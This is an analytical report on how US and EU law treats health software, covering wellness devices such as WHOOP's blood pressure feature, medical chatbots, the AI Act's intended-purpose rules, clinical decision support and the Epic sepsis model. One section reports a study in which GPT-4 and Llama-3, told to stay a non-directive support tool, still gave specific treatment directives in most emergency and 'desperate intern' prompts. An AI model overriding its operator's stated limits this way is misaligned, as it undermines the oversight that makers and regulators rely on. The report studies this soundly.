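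The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) sets out this division, which affects how easily the FDA can restore oversight. The agency can withdraw enforcement discretion by rewriting its guidance, but to bring excluded software back into the definition, it must formally find that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

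Under the FDA's current policy, *General Wellness* (2026), a company may make claims about weight, fitness, relaxation, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep or sexual function, as long as it does not mention a disease. The FDA's examples of acceptable claims include improving the flow of qi "energy". A company may also name a chronic disease if it says that a healthy choice "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it, and if the link between the choice and the disease is generally accepted. A company can therefore say that an app that records sleep and exercise may help someone live well with anxiety, but a claim that the same app helps treat an anxiety disorder would fall outside the policy.

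The product must also be low risk, which rules out anything that pierces the skin, sits inside the body or involves a hazard such as a laser. These conditions concern physical injury from the product, so they are a poor fit for software, where most of the danger comes from someone believing a wrong answer.

### The WHOOP dispute

In 2025 the FDA tried to limit the wellness category by considering more than a company's claims about its product. The Boston company WHOOP sells a fitness band with a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. The customer calibrates the band once with an ordinary blood pressure cuff. During sleep the band measures heart rate, heart rate variability and blood-flow patterns, and each morning the software estimates systolic and diastolic pressure. WHOOP trained the model behind these estimates on over 32,000 sleep sessions from more than 11,000 members, according to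 SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*.

WHOOP had no FDA authorisation for the feature and said it needed none because the purpose was wellness. The FDA disagreed in its warning letter of 14 July, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025). It argued mainly that an estimate of blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so anyone who sells one intends a diagnostic use. The agency had already cleared other monitors as devices even though their labels did not mention hypertension. It also pointed to the feature's green, yellow and orange gauge and to WHOOP's website, which advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights".

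The FDA considered WHOOP's disclaimers too weak to outweigh the product's design, and it had evidence that people were using the band to monitor their hypertension. It added that the feature was not low risk in any case. Someone with high blood pressure who gets a falsely low reading may put off treatment, and the disease often has no symptoms to alert them to the error.

WHOOP refused to switch the feature off, Bloomberg Law reported in *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices* describes how the FDA repeated its position in a September safety communication about all blood pressure devices, then reversed it four months later. The wellness guidance of 6 January 2026 includes among its examples of acceptable products a wrist-worn band that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure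 from an optical sensor.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, wrote that the new text "guts" the warning letter. They had thought the FDA's position was weak because the agency had invented the idea of an inherent association. But they were uneasy that the agency made such a large change without asking for public comment, and they wondered whether it had put innovation ahead of patient safety.

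The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. In its closeout letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), the agency cited the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the feature and its labelling, and said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified version. It did not find that the feature was no longer a device. It also did not describe the changes, so an outsider cannot tell from the letter how much WHOOP altered the software and how much it altered the wording.

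WHOOP met the FDA twice before the warning, stated its legal position openly and kept selling, so this is a poor example of a company escaping scrutiny unnoticed. The FDA eventually changed its criteria in a way that allowed the product, with some modifications, to stay on the market.

### One wristband, two sets of claims

The 2026 policy allows non-invasive sensors to report blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation for wellness purposes. The maker must not present the product as a substitute for an authorised device, and any values that resemble clinical ones need validation. Suppose a company builds a wristband with an optical sensor and writes two sets of materials for it.

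| | "Recovery band" | "Pressure monitor" |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised use | See how sleep and training affect your body | Keep track of your high blood pressure |
| Morning display | 148/94, beside your own average | 148/94, marked as hypertension |
| Message after a week of high readings | Outside the usual wellness range; talking to a health professional may help | You may have hypertension; ask your doctor about medication |
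| US status | Wellness product, if the company has validated the values | Medical device that needs FDA authorisation before sale |

Suppose 10,000 people buy each version, 3,000 in each group have high blood pressure, and the sensor gives one in ten of those a normal reading. Then 300 people in each group get false reassurance. The wording has some effect on the harm, since buyers of the monitor are more likely to rely on it instead of a cuff. But WHOOP's customers used their bands to monitor hypertension despite the disclaimers, so the difference may be small.

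The FDA would examine evidence of the monitor's accuracy before sale. The maker of the recovery band can rely on its own testing or on published literature, and the FDA does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products at all.

The line between the versions is also hard to draw. Gonzalez and Newberger found the policy inconsistent because it permits validated clinical values but forbids diagnostic thresholds. The company would have to invent a "wellness range" with no clinical meaning. It could tell a user to see a doctor but not that her reading was abnormal, which seems likely to confuse her. This restriction makes the product less useful to people with high blood pressure, to maintain the pretense that it isn't meant for them.

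There is still a reasonable case for the change. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, large companies had sold unregulated heart-rate monitors for years, while the FDA told smaller companies that asked for advice that similar products were medical devices. Many people who would never buy a blood-pressure cuff may also learn from a band that they should see a doctor. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) argues more broadly that consumers want diagnostic information and can already get it by uploading their lab results to ChatGPT.

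### Chatbots with no declared medical purpose

Unlike a blood pressure band, a general-purpose chatbot has no single function. It answers questions about chest pain as well as requests for recipes and computer code. Its maker can truthfully say that it did not build the product for medicine, but the public will use it for medicine anyway.

The two parts of the Snitem ruling lead to different conclusions about the chatbot. It works much like a reference library when a user asks about the side effects of ibuprofen, but if she pastes in her prescriptions and it warns her that two of them interact, it does what the French prescribing software did, which makes it a medical device by function. However, the CJEU also required a specifically medical purpose, and the legislators had stated that general-purpose software does not become a device when people use it in health care.

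OpenAI came closer to offering a medical device in January 2026 with ChatGPT Health, which helps people understand test results and prepare for appointments and can use health records they upload. The company says that the product supports medical care and "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this disclaimer should not keep the product from being treated as a medical device. They point out that the FDA can consider design and actual use, and that a company makes a design choice when it knows people will ask for diagnoses and does nothing to block those requests.

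Their argument is strongest where the product uses a person's own records, which distinguishes it from a medical website. It is weaker where they infer a purpose from missing safeguards. By that reasoning, a search engine would also be a diagnostic device, because it does not stop people from looking up symptoms. The best precedent for their view was the WHOOP letter, in which the FDA disregarded disclaimers because of what the product did, but the FDA has since retreated from that reasoning.

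### An experiment with instructions

Basing a chatbot's legal status on its maker's stated purpose works better if the chatbot keeps to that purpose. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether chatbots do so in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, using versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 from May and October 2024. They told each model that it was a support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it as a device, and that it must therefore support professionals without directing them. They also explicitly warned it against giving specific directives in emergencies.

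The researchers then made three requests in each of five specialties. They first asked for advice on preventive care, then for help with an emergency such as cardiac arrest, sepsis or an opioid overdose. Finally, they added a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran every scenario five times, for a total of 25 answers per model for each type of request, and repeated the protocol with 48 examples from FDA guidance added to the instruction. They counted an answer as device-like if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment directive.

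| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care, final answers | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| "Desperate intern", short instruction | 80% | 36% |
| "Desperate intern", with 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The examples did not change the overall rates in emergencies. They slightly lowered GPT-4's rate and doubled Llama-3's when combined with the intern's plea, but each cell had 25 answers, so these changes deserve little weight. In a few preventive cases, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal.

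Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That seems generous, because Llama-3 recommended aspirin for an acute stroke, and aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. Any bystander should follow some of the advice, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone for an overdose, and withholding it to protect a model's legal status would make the model worse. Other advice, such as starting intravenous antibiotics, made sense only for a trained clinician.

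The researchers found that stating a limited purpose in the models' instructions did not keep the models within it. This does not show that either model was legally a device, because the legal definition depends on the maker's intentions. The researchers classified answers instead, and they tested the models on a task for which neither company sold them. Both models are more than two years old, and newer ones follow instructions much better, so the percentages probably do not apply to them.

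In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put the same health questions to models released over several years. About 26 percent of answers from 2022 models contained a medical disclaimer, compared with about 1 percent from 2025 models. Disclaimers remained mainly in the terms of service, where few patients would read them.

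*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a study that gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35 percent, no better than a control group without them. Premarket review could catch this problem if it tested the product with its actual users, but a product outside the definition gets no such review.

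### The FDA's position in 2026

According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but as of September 2026 none used generative AI. The agency did not oversee commercial chatbots. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told the outlet that most generative tools in health care were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by doing administrative work. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added generative wellness recommendations to an over-the-counter product in 2024 and said it did not need to submit them for review.

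These companies may simply be building useful, low-risk products. But a company that declares a diagnostic purpose for its chatbot must complete a review that nobody has yet completed, while a competitor that disclaims that purpose can sell immediately. Friedman said that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" for the regulated route.

On 18 August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and invited comments until 19 October. The agency proposed ranking software functions by how strongly they direct an action and by what happens if their output is wrong. A chatbot that tells someone with chest pain to stay at home would rank high on both. But the ranking would apply only to devices, and the agency did not explain which chatbots are devices. It observed that some or all of the generative tools now used in health care may fall outside the focus of its oversight,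 according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance came years later. Meanwhile, the January wellness policy does not mention AI, and the Congressional Research Service found that developers and consumers cannot always tell whether it covers AI products.

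### The AI Act's rule for systems that can do anything

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its own materials, much as EU device law does. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which lies outside the intended purpose. Under these definitions alone, the provider of a general chatbot could avoid the high-risk class by never specifying a use.

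The European Commission tries to prevent this in paragraph 12 of its draft classification guidelines of May 2026. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and the provider could foresee them. The provider must describe any limits clearly and concretely, and keep them consistent across all its materials.

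Three hypothetical companies sell chatbots built on the same language model. Arden advertises "an assistant for anything" and excludes no uses, so its chatbot is high-risk. Birch forbids hiring uses in its terms of service but publishes a video in which a manager asks the chatbot to shortlist candidates, so its chatbot is also high-risk. Cedar states in its terms, manual, website and advertising that nobody may use its chatbot for hiring, lending, grading exams or any other listed purpose. Its chatbot is not high-risk, although it would rank résumés just as well as the others.

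Paragraph 12 therefore removes the advantage of saying nothing about a product's intended purpose, but a careful provider can still escape scrutiny by disclaiming certain uses. The Commission does not require Cedar to make its chatbot refuse the excluded requests. It is also unclear whether the chatbot's answers count among the materials that must be coherent. If they do not, a provider could exclude medical uses in every document while its product regularly gave diagnoses.

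If a recruitment agency ignores Cedar's terms and uses the chatbot to rank applicants, Article 25 can transfer the provider's duties to the agency because the agency has changed the system's purpose. This works when a business is responsible for the new use, but it does little for a woman who asks about her chest pain at home. The Act does not count people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so nobody takes over the duties that Cedar disclaimed.

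Software that gives medical advice can escape scrutiny in another way. Annex III lists the triage of emergency patients but not diagnosis in general. Diagnostic software becomes high-risk mainly through Annex I, and only if it is a medical device. The Medical Device Regulation defines that term, and its preamble says that general-purpose software is not a medical device. The Commission says that its principles on intended purpose apply to both annexes, but guidelines on the AI Act cannot widen a definition in another law. Arden's chatbot could therefore be high-risk because someone might use it to rank job applicants, yet fall outside the medical device rules when it diagnoses a patient.

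Developers can object that paragraph 12 goes beyond the Act. Article 3(12) refers to what the provider specifies, but the Commission uses foreseeability, which the legislators attached to misuse, to add purposes the provider never specified. Article 25 also assumes that some general-purpose systems are not high-risk until a customer changes their purpose. If every broadly marketed system were high-risk from the start, that provision would rarely apply. The Commission's best answer is that "for anything" is itself a statement of purpose, and that Article 25 would still apply in many cases where providers had properly excluded the listed uses.

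A practical objection is that a provider cannot easily test a chatbot for every listed use, from border control to exam grading, and would find it cheaper to forbid them all. Users could then lose valuable functions, or keep using them in breach of the terms with no safeguards. According to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb and others had a similar concern about the agency's 2022 guidance on decision software. They feared that developers would deliberately limit what their products could do to keep them from being regulated as medical devices.

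The guidelines are still a draft, so the Commission could rewrite paragraph 12. Providers have until December 2027 to decide whether to test their chatbots for those uses or add the exclusions.

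## Medical software exempted because a clinician can check it

In the United States, a company can sell software for diagnosing or treating patients without having it regulated as a medical device if the software advises a health professional who can check the advice. The industry calls such products clinical decision support, meaning software that gives professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. The FDA has exempted some of it on roughly this ground for most of the time since 1987.

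### From a draft policy to a statute

The idea goes back to a draft policy on computer products that the FDA published in 1987. According to *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023), the agency required no registration or premarket notification for four kinds of software: general-purpose programs, programs that licensed practitioners made for their own practice, programs for teaching and non-clinical research, and programs that left room for "competent human intervention". If a program left no such room, its maker had to notify the FDA before selling it.

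The last exemption suited the expert systems of the time. A doctor typed in a patient's symptoms, the program listed diseases that might explain them, and the doctor compared the list with her own opinion. *Genetic database software as medical devices* (Thorogood, Touré and colleagues, 2018) quotes the policy's rationale that a clinician would use judgment and experience to check the output before it affected anyone's health.

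The FDA issued a second draft of the policy in 1989 and followed it until 2005 without ever finalising it. By then medical software had become so varied and complex that the agency withdrew the draft, which it replaced only piece by piece. In 2013, for example, it announced in guidance on mobile apps that it would oversee those that turned a phone into a medical device, such as a heart monitor, but not most simpler ones.

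Congress revived the exemption for software that a clinician can check, and gave it more legal force, in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which also excluded wellness software from the device definition. The FDA could drop its own policy at any time, but it cannot regulate software that the Act excludes as a device without formally finding a serious risk.

Congress also made the check more demanding. The old policy required only that a clinician be able to step in. A nurse who sees "risk: 71 percent" with no explanation can step in, because she can ignore the number. Under the Cures Act, the maker must also intend her to be able to review the reasons for the number.

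### The four criteria

The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software must meet all four criteria to qualify, and software risky enough for the highest device class cannot qualify. The examples below come from the FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

| Criterion | A product that passes | A product that fails |
|---|---|---|
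| 1. Does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a sensor or laboratory instrument | Lists follow-up options based on a radiologist's written report of low bone density | Ranks possible diagnoses from the appearance of an abnormality in an image |
| 2. Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Uses a lung patient's age and average daily steps to list follow-up options | Proposes a diagnosis from information that no accepted source supports |
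| 3. Supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
| 4. Lets the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation | Ranks cancer drugs and supplies the full studies behind the ranking | Ranks depression treatments without supplying the full studies |

The first criterion depends only on the kind of data that goes into the software, not on how accurate the software is or how well its maker explains it. If a doctor has written in the record that a patient has an irregular heartbeat, that note is medical information, and exempt software may use it. Five successive intervals between heartbeats, stored in the same record, are a pattern, and software that interprets them is a device. One glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but readings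 from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. The FDA admits a continuum between medical information and patterns.

Most AI devices authorised by the FDA analyse medical images, so this criterion keeps a large part of medical AI under review. It is also hard to evade, because a company cannot claim that an X-ray is not a medical image.

The second criterion largely mirrors the first. In the FDA's list of device examples, every product that fails the second also fails the first. It matters by itself mainly for unusual data. Suppose a company predicts depression from how fast people type on their phones. In 2022 the FDA accepted only information that clinicians would normally discuss with each other or with patients, which probably excluded typing speed. Since January 2026 it has also accepted less familiar information if well-understood sources support its relevance to care. (The FDA does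 not say which criterion the unsupported diagnosis in the table fails, but the second fits best.)

The third criterion denies the exemption to software that advises patients, which the FDA considers a device. A company that sells a chatbot to the public therefore cannot rely on this exemption and has to disclaim a medical purpose instead. The exemption covers some software for professionals that the EU regulates. The FDA's examples of exempt software include alerts about drug interactions, one of the functions that made prescribing software a medical device in the EU's Snitem ruling. EU law has no equivalent exemption for software that only informs a decision. It puts such software in class IIa by default, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death (*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, 2026).

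The fourth criterion concerns the clinician as well as the software. The FDA recommends that the maker describe the intended users and patients, the required inputs, how it developed and validated the algorithm, and what is missing or unusual in a particular patient's data. The cancer and depression programs in the table both search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a patient. The depression program is a device because its maker does not supply the full studies, show which ones best match the patient, or list the drugs' warnings. The maker could exempt it by adding that material, without changing the ranking.

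That is probably a good incentive, since doctors should have the studies. But Congress based the criterion on the maker's intent. The software must be "intended for the purpose of enabling" an independent review, and nobody has to show that clinicians do one. The FDA says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases".

Australia adopted a similar exemption in 2021. Its regulator does not require registration for software that only supports a health professional's decisions, does not directly process images or signals from another device, and is not meant to replace clinical judgment. According to *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, an article on harm from faulty decision support, the clinician's independent role helps shield developers from the regulator's attention.

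### One recommendation or several

The FDA took almost six years to finalize its interpretation of the American criteria, then changed it little more than three years later. According to Thorogood and colleagues, the FDA proposed in an early draft that a user should be able to reach the same recommendation without the software. The final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (September 2022), did not include that test but was stricter in other ways. According to *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, an analysis by the law firm Akin Gump, several types of software that would have been exempt under a 2019 draft no longer qualified.

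The main change was to the third criterion. In 2022 the FDA decided that software is directing the clinician, not "recommending", if it gives a single diagnosis or treatment, a risk score for a disease, a treatment plan for a specific patient, or advice on an urgent decision. Its reason was automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. Doctors are more likely to accept an answer when it is the only one they see, and doctors in a hurry have no time to look for alternatives.

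Another law firm's commentary, King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, objected that this reading conflicts with the statute, which only requires software to support or provide recommendations to a professional. The objection is strong because Congress set no minimum number of recommendations, and a colleague who suggests one drug has still made a recommendation. Senator Bill Cassidy complained in April 2024 that the FDA had departed from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. The 2022 reading also gave developers whose software found one good treatment an incentive to add a worse one so that the output would count as a list.

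On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance, to which it made minor corrections later that month. It removed the statement about risk scores and moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in an emergency has no time to review anything. The FDA still held that software giving a single specific recommendation fails the third criterion, but it announced enforcement discretion where "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria.

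| Software function | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Device | Device in law, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Device | Device in law, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
| Matches a patient's diagnosis and biopsy to a specific cancer drug | Device | Not a device, if the match follows the drug's approved labelling and the doctor can review its basis |
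| Identifies patients who may be addicted to opioids | Device | The FDA deleted the example |
| Predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours | Device | Device |
| Detects sepsis and alerts staff | Device | Device |

The first three functions changed status without any change in the software. A company that had written a heart-risk predictor in 2023 needed FDA authorisation to sell it on 5 January 2026, but not the next day. The cancer program is now outside the definition altogether, although the FDA also reworded that example to tie it to the drug's labelling. The opioid program's status is now unclear. Its single output might qualify it for enforcement discretion, but it also uses geographical data, which the FDA might not accept as medical information.

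The FDA's own examples fit poorly with the condition that only one option is clinically appropriate. A risk estimate is not an option, and more than one antibiotic is often suitable for an infection. Another example sends patients with chronic back pain either to conservative treatment or to a surgeon, and both must be reasonable for some of them. In practice, the FDA seems to tolerate most non-urgent software that shows one answer, as long as it doesn't use images or unfamiliar data and a professional makes the final decision.

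The maker also decides whether only one option is appropriate. If the maker is wrong, the software doesn't show the doctor a reasonable alternative, which is the mistake she is least likely to notice.

Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA relaxed its policy. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the new text is not a "fundamental deregulatory shift", and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental, while Medmarc considers them a significant relaxation. Most of the examples stayed the same, but the revision can determine whether a company that sells risk scores needs premarket review.

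### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic patient record software, built a model that repeatedly scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA review.

Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They reviewed 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They worked out when the model's score would have triggered an alert and compared those alerts with the 2,552 stays in which the patient developed sepsis.

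The model identified 33 percent of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. It would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent of all stays, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

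Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. The researchers did study one hospital system and one main threshold, and a lower threshold would have caught more cases but also raised more false alarms. But tuning would not have brought the model's overall score up to the level Epic reported, because it only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

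The study also exposed a limit to relying on a clinician's review. A nurse who examines a flagged patient can recognise a false alarm, but in the 1,709 cases the software missed, it gave her no alert to review. Doctors and nurses recognised many of those cases by themselves, though staff who rely on the alarm may watch patients less closely.

In a second Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues counted only the predictions the model made before clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Its score fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model had apparently been picking up signs of the clinicians' own suspicion, such as the tests they ordered, so a doctor who took its alert as independent confirmation would have been relying partly on her own suspicion.

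These results are for the first version of the model. Epic released a new version in 2022, with a different definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

The FDA has since clarified its position on sepsis alarms. In its 2022 guidance, it listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as a device, and it kept the example in 2026. In April 2024 it authorised a sepsis risk score from Prenosis for patients whom a clinician already suspects of having sepsis. In May 2026 it cleared the first product that continuously monitors all inpatients for sepsis, made by Bayesian Health, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. Bayesian Health says that continuous monitoring tools had "historically sat outside FDA oversight".

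For more than three years, the FDA classified these alarms as devices but did not visibly enforce that classification. Hospitals went on using alarms that the FDA had not cleared, and there is no publicly known case in which it forced one off the market.

In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, had approved an extra payment for hospitals that use its monitor. Only products with FDA authorisation qualify, so makers of similar alarms now have a financial reason to seek review, which may influence them more than the guidance did.

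### How often clinicians catch mistakes

Experiments suggest that professionals who can review a recommendation often fail to notice when it is wrong, although the exemption is based on the assumption that they usually will.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong.

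| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

They had the image in front of them and could take as long as they wanted, which is close to ideal for an independent review. Even so, the most experienced group followed a wrong suggestion, or made some other mistake, more than half the time. (Software that reads mammograms is a device in any case. The experiment matters here for what it shows about the reviewers.)

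Explanations may not help much either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73 percent correctly. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, which, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw images highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. The highlighted areas were often irrelevant, which should have been a warning, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two declines was too small to rule out chance.

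No patient could be harmed by a wrong answer in either experiment, so the participants may have been less careful than usual. But they also saw mistakes far more often than they would with a good product. People who rarely see a system fail tend to check it less, so reviewers may do worse in practice.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that regulators use a tool's stated purpose to distinguish software that informs a decision from software that drives it, but the tool's actual influence depends on how doctors behave. A list of three treatments can drive a decision if every doctor picks the first. The FDA's preference for lists has some logic, since a list at least shows the doctor that there are alternatives, but the agency also accepts ranked lists, in which the top entry serves as a recommendation.

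Exempt software may still do more good than harm. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, doctors working without software make the wrong decision for 2,000. With a tool, they follow all its correct recommendations and catch 45 percent of its mistakes, about the same share as the very experienced radiologists did. If the tool is wrong 5 percent of the time, it makes 500 mistakes and 275 reach patients, far fewer than the 2,000 without it. If it is wrong 40 percent of the time, 2,200 mistakes reach patients, more than the doctors would have made alone. The tool stops being useful when its error rate passes about 36 percent, or 25 percent if the doctors catch only a fifth of its mistakes.

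In this example, the tool's accuracy matters much more than the quality of the doctors' review. Premarket review would examine that accuracy, but under the exemption the FDA relies on the doctors' review, and the maker only has to describe its own validation.

### Reviewing a model that nobody can read

When the FDA wrote its first draft, a doctor could in principle trace the rules of an expert system, but nobody can trace a neural network with billions of parameters that way. Thorogood and colleagues discussed the view that inscrutable algorithms would erode the exemption because users could no longer work out a recommendation for themselves. If the FDA had kept its early test, which required that the user be able to reach the same recommendation alone, many of today's models would probably count as devices.

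The agency changed what it expects a doctor to review. In its current guidance, it lists AI and machine learning among the acceptable methods and asks the maker to describe the software's data and the results of its clinical studies. A doctor who reads this material learns how well the model worked on other patients, but not necessarily why it made a particular recommendation for the patient she is treating.

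The FDA also relaxed the wording in January 2026. In 2022 it recommended a summary of the "logic or methods" behind the software. It now recommends a summary of the "general approach", which "could include" the logic or methods, at a level of detail that suits the user. The change is practical, because a busy doctor has no use for a technical appendix, and the FDA warns makers against overloading her with information. But in one of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, is still a device partly because its maker does not tell the doctor which variables most influenced the result. It is unclear how many makers of complex models could honestly meet that requirement.

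Secrecy can make a simple model just as hard to review. The first Epic model was a regression, so anyone with its weights could have calculated a patient's score by hand. But Epic treated it as proprietary, so outsiders could not easily examine it. The FDA's recommendations apply "whether or not it is proprietary", but they concern background information, and the maker does not have to publish the weights.

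Whether a doctor can check an answer depends more on the type of answer than on the type of model. Suppose a language model recommends a blood thinner and links to the relevant page of a clinical guideline. The doctor cannot follow the model's computation, but she can read the page and see whether it fits her patient. If she does, she has some protection even when the model writes a fluent justification for a bad choice.

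Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of a heart attack within ten years at 23 percent. No reference text can confirm that number for one person. The only good test is to follow thousands of patients who received similar scores and count the heart attacks. A doctor treating one patient can't run that test, though a researcher or regulator can. The FDA has therefore relaxed its oversight of risk scores even though clinicians are poorly placed to check them. It limits the danger by not extending the relaxed rules to software that makes urgent predictions or uses unfamiliar kinds of data.

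### The cost of stricter review

The best argument for a wide exemption is that good decision support saves lives and review delays it. In a study of 764,707 patient encounters at five hospitals, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, Bayesian Health's system detected 82 percent of sepsis cases, and physicians confirmed about one alert in three. When clinicians acted on an alert in time, patients were 18 percent less likely to die in hospital.

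A study of a different Epic product, the Deterioration Index, found a similar effect. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that mortality fell by 18 percent after the hospital group RWJBarnabas combined the index with automatic alerts to its rapid response teams. In a hospital where 150 patients a year die of sepsis, a reduction of that size would save 27 of them, so a year's delay would do serious harm.

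The Bayesian Health result may overstate the benefit, because the researchers did not randomize which alerts got a quick response, and wards that respond quickly may also be better staffed. The result also complicates the argument about delay. The five hospitals were using the product years before the FDA cleared it, so the clearance requirement did not keep it from those patients. But hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model just as freely, and nobody published a large independent test of it until it was in wide use.

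A requirement that the FDA enforced would cost more, so some companies would give up and others would remove useful functions to stay exempt. Nobody seems to have measured how many tools the 2022 guidance held back. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to beneficial tools. The Chamber is right to mention both directions, because hospitals that have had a bad experience with one alarm may be slower to trust a better one.

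Hospitals that build their own models are a particular problem. In 1987 the FDA exempted programs that practitioners made for their own practice. Such a program might have served one clinic then, but a large academic hospital can now build a model that affects every inpatient. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. He would neither regulate them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

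The FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI describes a ranking under which the agency would demand more evidence for higher-ranked functions. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, describes the scale for how independently a function acts, which runs from information that directs no action to fully autonomous action. A sepsis alarm and a list of guidelines would sit at different points on that scale even if a clinician had the final say over both. The agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

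However, the ranking would cover only devices, and the Chamber asked the FDA to make clear that it does not apply to other software. Makers of software that meets the four criteria would still choose how much evidence of accuracy to collect, if any.

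## Decision tools that leave the final say to a person

The idea behind the FDA's exemption, that software needs less scrutiny when a qualified person can overrule it, also appears in laws on hiring, lending and other decisions about people. Some of these laws cover a tool only if it replaces human judgment or heavily influences it. Whether such a law applies to a company then depends on how its staff use the software, which outsiders can rarely observe.

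### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by race and sex every year, and must publish the findings and notify applicants. The employer may keep using the tool whatever the auditor finds, though other discrimination laws still apply.

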